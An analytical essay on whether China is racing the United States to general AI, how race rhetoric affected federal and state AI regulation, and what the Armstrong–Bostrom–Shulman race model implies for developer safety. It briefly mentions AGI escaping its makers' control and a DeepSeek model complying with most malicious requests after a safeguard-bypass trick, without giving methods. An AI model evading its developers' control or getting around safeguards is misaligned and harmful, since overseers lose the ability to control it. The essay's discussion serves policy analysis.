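Beijing's conduct over chips is the best evidence against the claim that China is racing the United States to general AI. Beijing has held back purchases of Nvidia's H200 even though Washington would allow them. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also describes pressure from China's leaders on AI developers to use domestic hardware. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably buy every good chip it could and worry about self-reliance later. Turning chips away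 makes more sense for a government that expects to compete for decades.

Chinese developers seem keener to race than their government. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect.

### The companies and the army

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the companies in the race are "predominantly" American, and this evidence counts against a simpler version of his argument in which all of them are.

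The argument that China isn't racing because it has no government AGI project has a weakness. The same test would have to apply to the United States, where private companies are also doing most of the work on AGI. If an American race can consist of companies that say they are building AGI and try to get there before their rivals, then Alibaba and DeepSeek could be in the same race, even with much less money and compute.

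However, Chinese executives' statements, like those of American executives, deserve some skepticism. A stated ambition to build AGI may attract investors and talented researchers even if the company spends little on it. The Chinese government also has more influence over companies' priorities than the American government does. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina collection, describes how officials use policies and slogans to push companies to upgrade existing industries and use limited compute efficiently. She calls the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse", but thinks it is also telling that there are any.

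That influence may be weakening in some areas. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, notes that the new plan gives leading companies "greater autonomy" in choosing technical routes for state-funded projects. If companies get more say over research, their interest in AGI will matter more.

The army's interest in AI is well documented. According to the defence publisher Janes, the five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. Anthropic says the military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support offensive cyber operations.

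In 2025 Triolo had claimed in The Cairo Review that all the companies developing China's most advanced models were civilian, with few or no links to the military. The two accounts can be reconciled, because an army can use a civilian company's model without helping to develop it. Still, Triolo's point is less reassuring than he intended, since a civilian model can be useful in a war. Military purchases are evidence of military competition, but they don't show that anyone in the army is trying to build AGI.

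Chinese authorities have also told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. According to a Reuters report that Amadori and colleagues cite, officials feared that Americans might press travellers for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. A government might take such precautions to protect any valuable industry, but travel limits are also a step towards secrecy, one of the signs that Rendall and colleagues look for. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see anything like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

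Another possible sign is that Chinese developers may be publishing less. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought Beijing's support for open models was unlikely to fade soon. By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. Laboratories have an ordinary commercial reason to do this, since it is hard to charge much for a model that anyone can download.

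Rendall and colleagues, whose paper cites news from September 2026, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Their conclusion covers only what China says and does in public, and they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The quality of Chinese models is better evidence of what Chinese developers can do than of what the government wants, though people often treat it as proof that China is racing. It does affect how quickly China could join a race if it chose to. The available measures of quality give somewhat different results.

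| Measure | Date | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of leading language models, from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 10 March 2026 | Chinese developers made 7 of the top 28 | How far each model is behind the best one |
| Time by which the best American models lead, as Anthropic reports it | May 2026 | At least several months | How well each country uses the models it has |
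| Total processing power of Huawei's chips as a share of Nvidia's, in a forecast that Anthropic cites | 2026 | 4 per cent | Other chipmakers, and Nvidia chips already in China |

The count, from Caixin Global, shows that China has several good developers and is second only to the United States, but it doesn't show whether China's seven models rank near the top or the bottom of the list. The time lag is more useful for judging a race, although Anthropic itself calls such estimates "necessarily uncertain". Anthropic also has commercial reasons to describe China as close enough to be dangerous but far enough behind for chip controls to look effective.

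China is evidently doing much better at models than at chips. In the forecast, Huawei falls further behind, to 2 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2027. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, gaps in the export controls, and distillation, which means training a model to imitate another model's answers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also reports accusations of large-scale distillation against Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

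If those accusations are true, Chinese developers may be less capable on their own than the small lag suggests. A laboratory that learns from American models can stay close behind them cheaply, but copying alone won't take it past them. This fits the usual view, as Chorzempa summarizes it, that Chinese laboratories are fast followers. Following closely is a sensible commercial strategy, and it would also leave China well placed if its leaders later decided to try for the lead.

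### The call for a Manhattan Project

In 2024 the review commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation presupposes that the United States has a competitor. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same month with *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which Rendall and colleagues cite when discussing people who may be exaggerating the threat.

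The commission's case for an emergency programme depends on evidence of an emergency. Altman's story of a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project dates from 2017, and eight years later Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could find no sign of major investment in one. The evidence from 2026 also offers little support. The Chinese government gave exploring AGI half a sentence and was reluctant to buy American chips, which is not what one would expect if it were rushing to build AGI.

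A defender of the recommendation could say that it doesn't depend on what China is doing now. If AGI would give its first owner decisive power, the United States might want it early in case China started later. This position is coherent, but it rests on a prediction about the technology, and the commission would still have to explain why an American crash programme wouldn't prompt China to start.

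The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent on both counts. Its early supporters feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but the Germans turned out not to have come close. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the Americans did.

### Could the race narrative make itself true?

The argument that the narrative is self-fulfilling goes roughly as follows. American officials say they are racing China for a decisive advantage. Chinese officials hear this and see American companies building enormous data centres while Washington restricts China's supply of chips. They can't be sure what the United States would do with superintelligence, so they prepare for the worst by starting their own programme. Americans then cite that programme as proof that China was racing all along.

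*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. They conclude that the United States should race too instead of trying diplomacy. Whether race talk can start a race depends on whether they are right about China.

An invented example shows why. Suppose Beijing gives a score to each possible outcome:

- If neither country races, China gets 10.
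- If only China races, it gets 8, since it wins but takes serious risks with safety.
- If both race, it gets 3.
- If only the United States races, China gets 0.

Beijing doesn't know what the United States will do. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the Americans are racing, holding back is worth 8 on average and racing is worth 7, so it holds back. At 60 per cent, holding back is worth 4 and racing is worth 5, so it races. Beijing switches to racing once its estimate passes 40 per cent. In this case, American speeches about dominance could start a race just by raising that estimate above 40 per cent.

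If Beijing valued winning alone at 12 instead of 8, racing would be the better choice at every probability, and American restraint would make no difference. People who say that China would race anyway are in effect claiming that its leaders see AGI this way. The leaders' present behaviour suggests that they don't, at least not yet, but they could if AGI began to look both achievable and controllable.

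Triolo thought in 2025 that the prophecy already appeared to be fulfilling itself. His later account of the five-year plans gives some support to the idea that American policy changes Chinese policy. The previous plan came before the main chip controls and before generative AI became the centre of the competition. The new one focuses more on security, self-reliance and control over critical technologies. This shows that China responded to American export controls by building up a domestic chip industry, but not that American talk about AGI made China want AGI.

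The rise in mentions of AI from six to 52 has the same problem. ChatGPT appeared between the two plans, and almost any government would have given AI more space in its plans afterwards.

Showing that the prophecy had come true would require evidence of a change and of its cause. The change should be fairly visible. The Chinese government might set a date for AGI, give most of the country's best chips to one or two laboratories, stop discouraging purchases of American chips, or put leading researchers under military secrecy. Any one of these could have another explanation, but several together would be hard to explain without a race.

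The cause would be much harder to establish. If Chinese officials changed course soon after an American announcement and cited it in internal discussions, that would be good evidence that race talk mattered. If they changed course after an American company released a startling new model, the model would be the more likely cause. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that his country was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a machine gun. He was reacting to what the model could do, and might have written the same if no American politician had ever mentioned a race.

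## Has race talk weakened regulation at home?

Since 2021, American legislators have considered many rules for technology companies, while lobbyists and some legislators have warned that the rules would help China. Several of the rules failed, but it's hard to tell how much the warnings contributed, because most bills in Congress fail and the companies had many other arguments.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, considers the separate question of whether the warnings are right.

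### What the Regulation Sacrifice has to assume

Abiri sums up the Regulation Sacrifice (giving up safety rules to stay ahead) as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that this is a sensible plan only if three premises all hold:

- A lead that a country gains by deregulating has to last.
- Safety rules have to slow developers down enough to matter.
- Getting ahead has to add more security than hasty, lightly governed AI takes away.

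The plan depends on all three of these, so Abiri only has to show that one fails. He argues against all three, and the quality of his evidence varies a good deal.

He argues that leads don't last, pointing out that Chinese models nearly caught up even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. American AI companies also attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. He thinks leads disappear because knowledge spreads. Developers publish many of their models, researchers change jobs, and efficiency improves so fast that the cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years.

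This is good evidence that nobody has yet turned a lead in AI into a permanent one. But people who expect AI systems to take over AI research think even a short lead could start to grow once that happens, and figures from 2024 can't test that. A cheap copy of last year's best model also doesn't make next year's cheaper to build.

A short lead can also support the opposite conclusion. If the United States is only several months ahead, a rule that delays its developers by three months uses up much of the lead. Abiri would answer that such a brief lead isn't worth protecting, though he acknowledges that this depends on what a country could do with a few months.

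### Do safety rules slow companies down?

Abiri denies that rules slow companies down much. He also argues that well-designed rules often help them, mostly using evidence from other industries.

| Example | What Abiri reports | Why it proves less than it seems to |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's use of shared data standards | IBM cleared outside data for use 58 per cent faster | IBM was reporting on its own programme, not on a law |
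| Britain's "sandbox" for new financial products | Authorisation took 40 per cent less time, and firms that finished testing attracted far more investment than their peers | Stronger firms may be more likely to enter and finish |
| American drug approval | The median review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 | It compares a slow regulator with a faster one |
| A survey of institutional investors | 57 per cent called regulatory clarity the main spur to market growth | The survey was about digital assets, not AI |
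| Environmental law | An analysis of 58 studies found that regulation encourages innovation | Another review he cites found only small effects on competitiveness |

The drug example may even help his opponents. A review of nearly ten months could use up the whole American lead.

A sandbox lets selected firms test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Senator Ted Cruz, a prominent opponent of AI regulation, introduced a bill in September 2025 to create one for AI companies, Axios reported. Abiri's evidence supports Cruz's bill at least as well as it supports new safety rules.

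Abiri's argument relies heavily on environmental regulation. He cites the Porter hypothesis, the idea that well-designed environmental standards can prompt enough innovation to more than cover the cost of compliance. He also credits California's rules on zero-emission cars with starting the electric vehicle revolution and producing Tesla.

The comparison is fair in one respect. Pollution and unsafe AI can both harm people who never bought the product, so companies may neglect the problem until a law makes them work on it. But there are some important differences:

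- A foreign carmaker that sells in California has to meet the same standard as Tesla. An American rule on how to train or test a model may not bind a Chinese developer that sells elsewhere.
- Carmakers had decades to adapt, while the argument about AI is often over months.
- Emissions rules encouraged cleaner cars. AI safety rules would probably encourage better safety methods, which are valuable but may not help anyone build the most capable model first.

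The review that found only small effects on competitiveness appears in one of Abiri's footnotes. It's less striking than the Tesla story but supports his argument better, because he only needs to show that rules don't have to slow companies down much, not that they make companies faster.

He also concedes that bad rules can be expensive. He says the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks. The cost of an AI rule would depend on what it required. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can publish a safety plan cheaply, but waiting for a licence could delay it by months.

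### Does speed make a country safer?

Abiri is most persuasive on whether speed makes a country safer. He considers three periods, borrowed from Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the first year or so, the main dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. Over one to three years, AI might help people make biological weapons. Later, AGI might escape its makers' control.

For each period, Abiri asks whether removing rules would help, and finds that it would remove the means of protection. For instance, researchers want AI companies to attach tamper-evident labels to images and videos so that others can trace their origin. The large developers promised such features in 2023, but he finds they have introduced them only sporadically. He doubts they will do much more unless the law requires it.

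To guard against biological weapons, he wants governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and require tests of powerful models before release. He also argues that safeguards have to come before AGI, because a company may not be able to recall or repair a system that has escaped its control.

He is right that scrapping all such rules would be reckless, but some rules may not be worth the delay. If AI spreads as quickly as Abiri says, an American company might hold back a dangerous model for three months, only for a foreign developer to publish a similar one. The delay would give banks and hospitals time to repair their software, but it would only postpone the danger.

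One of his examples of AI spreading out of control is also mistaken. He writes that the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the news report he cites is from 2023 and is about Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta published Llama 3's weights itself.

Abiri makes a good case against the claim that any safety rule would mean losing the race. He doesn't show that rules have no downsides, and some people who invoke China are objecting to a particular rule rather than to safety rules in general.

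### Congress and California, 2021–2024

The China argument appears to have worked well in Congress. None of the antitrust bills that the technology lobby attacked on national security grounds in 2021 became law. Neither did the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed by invoking China, according to the AI Now Institute.

But people who wanted more privacy regulation also helped to stop the privacy bill. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi then declined to bring it to a floor vote, partly because it would have overridden stronger protections in California, her home state.

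The antitrust bills fit the critics' account better, since the companies' allies used the China argument prominently and the bills died without a vote of the full House or Senate. But the companies also told voters that the bills would spoil popular products such as Amazon Prime, so senators who worried about annoying customers had a reason to oppose the bills that was unrelated to China.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the safety-testing bill that Andreessen Horowitz's campaign had warned would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His veto message did not mention China, and he objected instead that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone was using them in risky settings.

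A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in the meantime, so opponents could argue more convincingly that China was close behind. But SB 53 was milder than the bill Newsom had vetoed, and this explains his two decisions better than race talk does.

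### The fight over state laws

The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was the most direct test of the China argument, because the moratorium's supporters used that argument so openly. In May 2025 Cruz held a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, he said that America should beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". At the hearing Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also said that "we want to win against China", and Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

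On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By then the moratorium had so little support that even Cruz voted to remove it. Although nearly all senators wanted to beat China, they were unwilling to suspend state AI laws for that purpose.

The Trump administration then tried to limit state AI regulation without Congress. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which presented light regulation as necessary to win a race with America's adversaries. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the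 two conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how Colorado nevertheless replaced its AI law before any court had ruled. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original law. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder one, based on notifying people, which EPIC says removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

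Colorado is probably the best example of a state retreating on AI regulation while under federal pressure. But Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, so he may have wanted to change it anyway.

The White House also opposed a bill from its own party in Utah, HB 286 by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and the senate did not pass it. *Broadband Breakfast's White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable' (2026)* quotes the letter, but the quoted text doesn't mention China. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so the letter doesn't seem to have hurt him with voters.

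Other states went ahead with AI legislation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, then signed it the same month that Trump issued his order against state laws. California's SB 813 and Illinois' SB 315 also passed. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked him to veto it, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment".

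Proposals in Congress have become much narrower. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said later, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

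In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. In November, Trahan announced changes that would let state laws stand if they protected people more than the federal law. The changes looked more likely to become law than they would have a month earlier, because Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House.

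### The order that Trump postponed

The clearest case of a politician citing China as his own reason for delaying action on AI came on 21 May 2026, when Trump postponed an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before he was due to sign it. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, as Binkley reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

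The draft was very mild. Much of it directed the government to protect its own computer systems. It also invited developers to give the government their most capable models between 14 and 90 days before release, so officials could look for security risks. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) compares this with Joe Biden's 2023 order, which compelled companies to share their safety test results. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the draft was voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

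David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump that morning. He reportedly warned that voluntary testing could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, adds that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models, made similar calls.

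But the industry wasn't united. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they favoured the voluntary system. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) describes technology companies as "broadly supportive" of testing, with some questions about the details, including whether a company that had given a model to the American government could also let allied countries test it before release.

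The postponement has other explanations. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people familiar with the plans, who said that several chief executives couldn't attend. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation". Still, the president named China himself, only hours after someone had reportedly made that argument to him, which is better evidence of influence than exists for any of the bills.

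The delay was short. On 2 June the White House released a version of the order that asked companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). The China argument did not prevent the testing, but if Trump required the shorter period before he would sign, it may have reduced the government's testing time by as much as 60 days per model.

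Thirty days may also be a reasonable compromise. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the original order, but they accepted that 90 days is a real drawback in a fast-moving field and questioned whether the government had enough staff. One critic of the plan noted that companies had recently released six models in three months.

The administration was meanwhile restricting one American model without any general rule. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos because of national security concerns. It didn't examine wider access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as closely, although tests had found that model almost as capable. Officials were therefore already holding back an American company despite their worry that oversight would slow the country down, and other developers had no clear way to know when they might face similar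 restrictions.

### Data centres

The China argument has also come up in disputes over planning and electricity. In its 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers". It warned that American developers might have to move abroad if they couldn't get enough energy, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. The federal government has been receptive, but it often can't overrule a town that opposes a data centre.

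Some supporters of data centre construction have accused their opponents of serving China. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) reports that the investor Kevin O'Leary said China was funding the movement against data centres, and that Fox News had to retract its coverage of his claims. Food & Water Watch is part of that movement and wants a national moratorium on new data centres.

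Invoking China doesn't seem to have worked very well locally. The campaign group says that by July opponents had defeated more than $130 billion worth of proposed projects in 2026, and that New York had enacted a one-year pause. Its total may include projects that developers cancelled for other reasons, such as failing to find a customer.

Food & Water Watch argues that America doesn't need such large data centres because China isn't racing to AGI. This makes the local case against data centres depend on China more than it needs to. A family whose electricity bill is rising can fairly object whether or not China is racing, and a company may want a data centre to serve its customers either way.

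### What voters think

Polling suggests that even Republican voters want more oversight than the Trump administration has offered. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed Republicans in May 2026 and found that 79 per cent wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. Kahn doesn't give the sample size, and the institute has an interest in the result.

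Other evidence supports the same conclusion. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll in November that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll shows that voters cared about AI, but it doesn't show which policy they wanted.

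These polls can't show whether race talk changes people's minds. A researcher could test this by telling one of two random groups that safety testing might help China catch up, then asking both groups the same question about testing and comparing their answers. Even if the warning cut Republican support from 79 to 70 per cent, most Republicans would still favour testing, and legislators would have little basis for blaming their inaction on public fear of China.

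### Conflicting laws, and China's own

The best practical argument for overriding state laws is that a company operating nationwide may have to follow fifty sets of rules. At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws, some of which make a company check its users' ages while others restrict the personal information it would need to do so. He also warned that states might define AI differently, and that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

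These costs are real but easy to exaggerate. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on how much state laws slow adoption, which is disputed.

The worry about small businesses also hardly applies to the safety laws that frontier developers dislike. Utah's failed bill would have covered only developers that use enormous amounts of computing power, and it reserved its heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year, which can afford to comply with several states' laws.

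If the problem is inconsistency, Congress could solve it with a strict national law as easily as with a lax one. Alan Butler of EPIC proposed in the same debate that Congress match the strongest state protections. Schruers said he wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." That may leave room for a deal, though Trahan's version wouldn't give him full consistency, because states could still add stricter rules.

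Sacks combined the complaint about costs with a claim about China, writing in January 2025 that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" and that China obviously would not.

China issued binding rules for generative AI in July 2023. They require companies to register their algorithms and pass security assessments before offering certain services to the public. Abiri cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Later approvals came faster, and companies had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025.

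This is a good answer to the claim that Chinese companies face no rules, but it's weaker evidence that American safety rules would barely slow companies down. Chinese regulators devote much of their effort to political content, and the country might have caught up faster without regulatory delays. Beijing seems to worry about such delays too, since it dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules before issuing them. The legal scholar Angela Zhang thinks China's fairly lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

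### Did race talk change the outcomes?

Legislators and governors heard the argument about competing with China both before they rejected AI rules and before they approved them, so it can't by itself explain their decisions. It may have mattered more in the White House, where its proponents had to persuade only one person. Senators answer to voters, governors and state legislators, many of whom wanted to keep their states' laws and could have more influence than a lobbyist.

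Congress has also failed to act on AI when nobody needed to mention China. In September 2026 some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. A draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers has stalled as well, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Disagreements over who should be in charge can stop a proposal even without race talk. Before Trump postponed his May order, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were arguing over which of them would test the models.

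The race argument could have more effect before a bill reaches a vote. A legislator who expects opponents to accuse her of helping China may propose a weaker bill, and vote counts would not show this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Neither requires them to get permission before releasing a model, although most Republicans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous one. Fear of losing to China may partly explain why these laws are so modest. But California and New York also want to keep AI companies and the taxes they pay, and would want that even if China had no AI industry.

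## Does race talk make AI developers less careful?

Under laws such as California's SB 53, AI developers still decide how long to test a model and when to stop training it. Critics say that race talk pushes developers to hurry these decisions. Some people who want America to win reply that developers can take the time to be careful only if they are well ahead of their rivals. A mathematical model from 2013 supports both claims.

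### Safety, speed and enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The journal AI & Society published the paper in 2016. The model depends mainly on three quantities:

- **Capability** is how quickly a team could build the AI if it took no precautions.
- **Safety** is the chance, from 0 to 1, that a team's AI would not cause a disaster.
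- **Enmity** is how much a team minds a rival's safe success. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 minus its enmity.

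Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader chooses a safety level *s*, and the follower decides whether to try to overtake. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is its enmity. To overtake, it has to make up the whole gap by taking fewer precautions, cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff is then also just below *s* − *d*.

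So the follower gains by overtaking only if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can stay in front with safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the follower gets nothing from letting the leader win, and the leader must cut its safety to 0.2 to stay in front. The chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent, though both teams are as capable as before. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would let the leader raise its safety back to 0.4.

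### Less hostility or a bigger lead?

Critics of the race narrative can point to the effect of enmity on how careful developers are. Aschenbrenner in effect set enmity close to 1 when he wrote that the free world's "very survival" was at stake in the race to AGI. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects.

Enmity also depends on how bad people think a disaster would be. Someone who expects a disaster to end humanity should find a rival's safe success fairly tolerable by comparison. Warnings about extinction may therefore partly offset the effect of warnings about China, if the same people believe both.

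In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate. It thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could put America 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and that this lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI.

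The company also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The differences are large, but they concern misuse by customers and provide little evidence about whether a developer could lose control of its own AI.

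A policy that increases the lead may also increase enmity. In the worked example, a lead of 0.4 with enmity of 1 allows as much safety as a lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.5. If chip controls doubled both America's lead and the hostility, developers would be no more careful. The model can't predict which effect would be larger in practice.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who co-wrote the 2018 Foreign Affairs essay on zero-sum thinking, doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer. In a footnote to *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, he cites a finding by Armstrong and colleagues that adding teams to a race can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability.

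That finding concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead, and it applies mainly where the danger is already small. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent. Adding teams lowers the danger only when capability matters much more than risk-taking. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, the same change lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1. Ding's better objection is that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, which he thinks Anthropic should at least acknowledge.

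### What teams know about each other

In the model, teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if they know neither team's capability, 67 per cent if they know both, and 78 per cent if each knows only its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a team that knows its rival is only just ahead.

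This suggests that constantly comparing American and Chinese models could do harm even if the comparisons are accurate. But companies can't easily remain ignorant of their own capabilities, since they test their models all the time. Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were close to complete ignorance in 2013, when they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Inaccurate comparisons could also do harm. Suppose the true lead is 0.4 and enmity is 1, but the leader has heard so much about China catching up that it thinks its lead is only 0.2. It will choose safety of 0.2 when its true lead would have allowed 0.4. Teams in the published model don't make such mistakes, but this small extension shows how a false narrative could reduce safety even if it makes nobody more hostile.

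### The limits of the model

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that they had simplified a good deal. In their model, every team feels the same enmity towards every other team, and teams know capabilities either exactly or not at all. There is no regulator, and precautions always slow a team down. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so a follower that later publishes an unsafe AI system does no harm.

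The model also doesn't include speeches and advertisements. To use it against race talk, a critic has to show that hearing about China makes executives and engineers care more about losing. That seems plausible for some of them, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents another model of an AGI race, in which the players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. Both would suffer from it regardless of who caused it, so the shared harm cancels out of their choice between moving and waiting, while the fear of coming second remains. If this model is closer to the truth, developers would cut corners simply because the reward for winning is so large, and toning down the rhetoric would do little to make them more careful.

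Competitors can, however, change how much they gain from winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a promise by every developer to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose each developer promises half and considers money going to these causes 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then effectively falls to 0.625, and a leader ahead by 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.32 instead of 0.2.

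Bova and colleagues mostly avoid the word "race", citing Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concerns about encouraging the narrative. Their proposal depends on developers trusting each other to pay. That trust might be possible between companies under the same courts, but it would be much harder between American and Chinese companies.

The lead in the model is also measured against the nearest rival, whichever country it comes from. Anthropic's rivals include OpenAI and Google, and keeping chips out of China does not increase its lead over them. Even if the United States were two years ahead of China, American companies could be only a few weeks apart and still under pressure to hurry.

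### Losing control of the winner

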